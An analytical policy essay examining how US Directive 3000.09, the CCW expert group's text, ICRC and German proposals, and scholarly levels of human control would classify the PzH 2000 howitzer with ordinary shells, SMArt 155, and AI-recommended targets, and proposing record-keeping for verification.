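The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. No later revision is known, and Sari (2026), a paper on target selection, still cites the 2023 version. The directive does not bind Germany or the other owners of the PzH 2000, but it shows how a large military sets limits on autonomous weapons.

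US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them, while semi-autonomous weapons do not. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator", as quoted in the *Defense Primer* (2024).

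The directive excludes unguided munitions, so it does not cover ordinary howitzer shells. If it did, the gun would count as semi-autonomous, although the wording fits artillery badly. According to Sari, the directive defines an operator as a "person who operates a platform or weapon system". That definition suits a pilot who both picks a target and attacks it, but the observer and the commander who select a howitzer's targets do not operate the gun.

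SMArt 155 is harder to classify. The directive covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" (annotated text, CNAS 2023). SMArt 155 selects targets, but the shell is unguided and its submunitions drift down on parachutes, so it is debatable whether they count as guided. If they do, the classification depends on the mission. The directive treats "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous when their users' tactics make it likely that the sensors will find only targets a person has chosen. Firing SMArt 155 at a tank platoon in open country, with an observer watching, could meet that condition. If a commander instead fired it into a wood where tanks might be hiding, the condition would not be met and the shell would count as autonomous.

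If AI recommended its targets, the howitzer would still fall under the looser rules for semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, such a weapon may find potential targets and point them out, provided that an operator decides which to engage. A US Senate bill, S.4697, defines semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way. Its text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, includes "cuing potential targets to human operators" among the functions they may perform. Neither definition sets a minimum for what the operator must know or how long the review must take.

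### The text negotiated in Geneva

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked for more than two years from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if a person set the parameters of its targets.

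The PzH 2000 with ordinary shells falls outside this definition because it does not identify targets. This is still true when software recommends a target and an officer approves it.

If the officer does nothing, the legal classification under this definition could depend on the crew member who knows least about the target. Suppose software picks a target, headquarters uses passive approval and does not object, and the fire command goes straight to the gun. Nobody has decided on the target, but a soldier still loads the charge, and a government could argue that this is human intervention in the engagement. That argument would fail if an uncrewed howitzer fired on such a command, and the software, network and gun together would meet the definition.

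The word "operator" adds to the problem. It replaced "user" in the December draft, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. "User" was arguably better for artillery because it could more naturally include the commander who decides on an attack as well as the soldiers who handle the gun.

The group reworded the definition again before it adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair explained just before the adoption that the group understood the test to be what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose or primary function. A weapon remains within the definition if people choose only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to engage. The chair distinguished this from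 attacks in which people choose a "specific group of targets" themselves, such as a particular formation.

SMArt 155 fits the chair's description of a system that chooses within a class, since its sensors choose the vehicle. A government could reply, however, that a tank company under observation is a specific group. Nigeria welcomed the word "specific" for its clarity, according to another United Nations transcript, but it is unclear how the word applies to this shell. The capability test gives a firmer answer because the shell's capability stays the same whichever formation is chosen for a mission, and the submunition cannot tell the observed company's tanks from any other vehicle that matches its profile.

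SMArt 155 could remain lawful even if it counts as a LAWS. The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, it says states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its mission parameters without human involvement, and it should have a means of timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism. SMArt 155 has most of these limits built in. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall after firing can still satisfy the last measure by destroying itself.

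The adopted version may be weaker. In September, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations.

### What the ICRC and Germany want

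The ICRC welcomed the July 2026 draft but wanted two further rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It also proposed limiting the targets of all other LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier versions of the chair's text had contained such a limit.

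The second rule would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and returns to civilian service before the attack. A tank's status does not change with use like this, so an army could still use SMArt 155 against tanks. The people inside would be in as much danger as before, but the stored profile describes a vehicle. The rule would not prevent a sensor from mistaking a tractor for a tank. To prevent such errors, the ICRC relies on other parts of the draft, which require testing in realistic conditions and reliable identification of targets.

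The bus example describes the same kind of error as the outdated record of the school in Minab, but the ICRC's restriction would apply only to LAWS. An army could attack a building with a howitzer based on a ten-year-old label without breaking the restriction if a person approved the recommendation, though it might well violate the general duty to verify targets.

Germany has long treated the human role as central to the talks on autonomous weapons. In 2019 it called a definition of that role "the single most relevant deliverable" of the expert group, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* In 2022 Germany, France and several other European states proposed that states renounce lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions.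 Germany did not block the expert group's report, which passed by consensus in September 2026, but it was not among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations the following month.

Under the German approach, SMArt 155 belongs in the regulated tier because a commander orders its use against a particular type of target in a particular area. The threshold for the prohibited tier is very high. Few armies would want a weapon that had no place in their chain of command, so banning such weapons would restrict them little.

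The table compares the four approaches.

| Rule | Ordinary shells, targets chosen by people | SMArt 155 | Ordinary shells, targets recommended by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Outside, as unguided munitions | Disputed; if covered, semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on the mission | No special limits if an operator selects the target |
| CCW text | Outside | Probably inside, allowed with limits | Outside if a person approves |
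| ICRC's additions | No effect | Allowed against tanks | No effect if a person approves |
| Germany's two tiers | No effect | Regulated | Probably no effect if a person approves |

The four approaches differ most over SMArt 155, which engages a narrow class of military vehicles in a small area. They hardly differ over AI-recommended targets, where a single human approval exempts the gun from nearly all the special rules.

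### Should the required control vary with the weapon?

Amoroso and Tamburrini argued in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that no single formula could describe the right degree of human control for every weapon and use. They reject the Dutch view that control at the planning stage can be enough. A commander may know a fixed target well in advance, but a weapon that searches an area for hours can encounter a situation the commander never considered. They also reject one strict rule for all weapons and uses, because it would hamper defences against rockets, where a human veto may be enough.

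Their alternative starts from three things human control should do: stop malfunctions from harming protected people, make it possible to hold somebody responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and property. They adapt Noel Sharkey's scale into five levels, and the table adds examples from artillery.

| Level | Division of work | Example from artillery |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An observer reports a gun position and a commander approves the fire |
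| L2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | An officer picks one of the positions that software has marked |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | An officer accepts or rejects a single recommendation |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | An uncrewed howitzer fires at the software's target unless headquarters objects |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | SMArt 155 after it has left the barrel |

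By default, an army would have to use L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules. The "if" part would specify the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part would set the level. For example, L4 could be enough for MANTIS, a German system that protects bases against rockets and shells. L3 could be enough for a planned attack on a known target, because people have already made the decision and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, the rules should favour L1 and L2.

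The howitzer meets the default with ordinary shells but not with SMArt 155. In the longer version of their proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control, so they would rule out a shell that the ICRC's additions would allow. Nobody approves the vehicle that the submunition finally picks. This counts against the objection that a commander who fires at an observed tank company has in effect approved those tanks, which would amount to L3. A further exception for munitions that search a small area for a few seconds while somebody watches it would be in the spirit of their proposal, but they do not suggest one.

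Unlike the other approaches, the proposal distinguishes between choosing among several AI-recommended targets and approving a single one. But the boundary would be easy to manipulate. A developer could turn L3 into L2 by adding two implausible targets to the screen, and the officer would know no more than before. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this with separate requirements for training and design. They say operators should have access to the information behind a recommendation, in a form they can understand, and to the reasons for it.

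The exception that allows L3 for planned attacks looks less safe after Minab. The school was apparently on a list of known targets, which is the situation the exception covers. But the exception depends on a real check for changes, and apparently there was none. An "if-then" rule could address this by allowing L3 only if someone has confirmed how the site is being used within a fixed number of days.

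A uniform rule also has advantages. Soldiers can remember it, and governments cannot bargain for exceptions to suit weapons they already own. Amoroso and Tamburrini think such bargaining could break the diplomatic deadlock, since states that want to keep their missile defences would have less reason to oppose a treaty. For the PzH 2000, varying the requirement makes more sense, because the type of shell and the source of the target change the risk even when the gun is the same. The drawback is that the required level of human control then depends on the mission, so somebody has to record how each mission came about.

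### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty had hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference would start formal negotiations. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks a year and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

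The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, and that the United States and Russia were among the states opposed to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. In September it had said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

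The parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, titled its announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

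The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and criticised the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

The Swiss presidency has a point, because the group must now elaborate an instrument, where before it had to formulate elements of one. But the states that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can use the consensus rule again when the group must choose the instrument's legal form. Until then, armies may use the PzH 2000 in all three ways, subject to the general law of armed conflict, including its duties to verify targets and take precautions.

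### Would "people must select" be a good rule?

The howitzer suggests a rule that machines may execute an attack but people must select the target. This rule is easy to apply to ordinary shells fired at coordinates supplied by an observer. Whether it allows SMArt 155 depends on what "select" means. If choosing an area and a type of vehicle is enough, the rule allows the shell, but it also allows a munition that searches a hundred square kilometres for the same type. If a person has to choose the individual vehicle, the rule prohibits SMArt 155.

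AI-recommended targets expose a different weakness, because an officer who accepts a recommendation after ten seconds has formally selected a target. A better rule would state what a person must select and on what basis. It could require someone to choose each object, or each group of objects in a defined place, using recent information from a source other than the software that made the recommendation. This rule would be less elegant, but it would distinguish an artillery commander who questions an observer from a person who only presses "accept".

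Verification would be difficult for either version. An inspector who visits a PzH 2000 can count the seats, see that a soldier loads the charges and look for SMArt 155 in the magazine, but can't tell from any of this where the last fire command came from. Without modifying the gun, an army could connect its network to software that proposes targets, or switch headquarters from active to passive approval by changing a setting or giving an order. The limits in the cluster munitions exemption are easier to check because they concern the shell.

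Access to the code would be of limited help to inspectors. They could not easily confirm that the version they were shown was the one the army used in battle, and they could not predict from reading a large AI model how it would label a particular house. Governments are also unlikely to grant such access. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the expert group's report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

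A more promising approach is to record who or what proposed each target, who approved it and what information they based the approval on. The army's system could compute a short digital fingerprint of each record and deposit it with an outside body, which would learn nothing about the operation. If someone later altered the record, it would no longer match the deposited fingerprint. If each record also contained the fingerprint of the one before it, a missing record would leave a visible gap.

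Inspectors would not have to read everything. If a share *p* of missions broke the rule and the inspectors examined *n* missions at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one mission in 100 involves a violation, an inspector who samples 100 missions has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and an inspector who samples 300 has a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that the records are truthful and that the inspector can recognise a violation in them. A fingerprint proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was deposited, but not that the officer thought about the target. It also would not reveal missions that an army never entered into the system, although inspectors could look for these by comparing the recorded rounds with the ammunition used.

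Foreign inspectors may never see such files. National courts, parliaments and military investigators would be more likely to see them, and they need the same information, as the lawsuit over the bombed compound near Chora showed.

The current CCW approach would not require these records for a howitzer with AI-recommended targets, because the howitzer is not a LAWS. Under the December draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how "existing LAWS" identify and select targets, so connecting recommendation software to an ordinary howitzer would not trigger a review. The draft's call to reduce automation bias also applies only to LAWS, so it does not cover an officer who approves a list of recommended targets for a howitzer.

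States could close the gap without changing the definition of an autonomous weapon. A separate rule could apply whenever software recommends a target for attack, whatever weapon fires at it. The rule could require approval by a named person, a recent check of the target against an independent source, and a record of both. An army could comply without modifying its PzH 2000s, because all the changes would be in the headquarters that send the guns fire commands.
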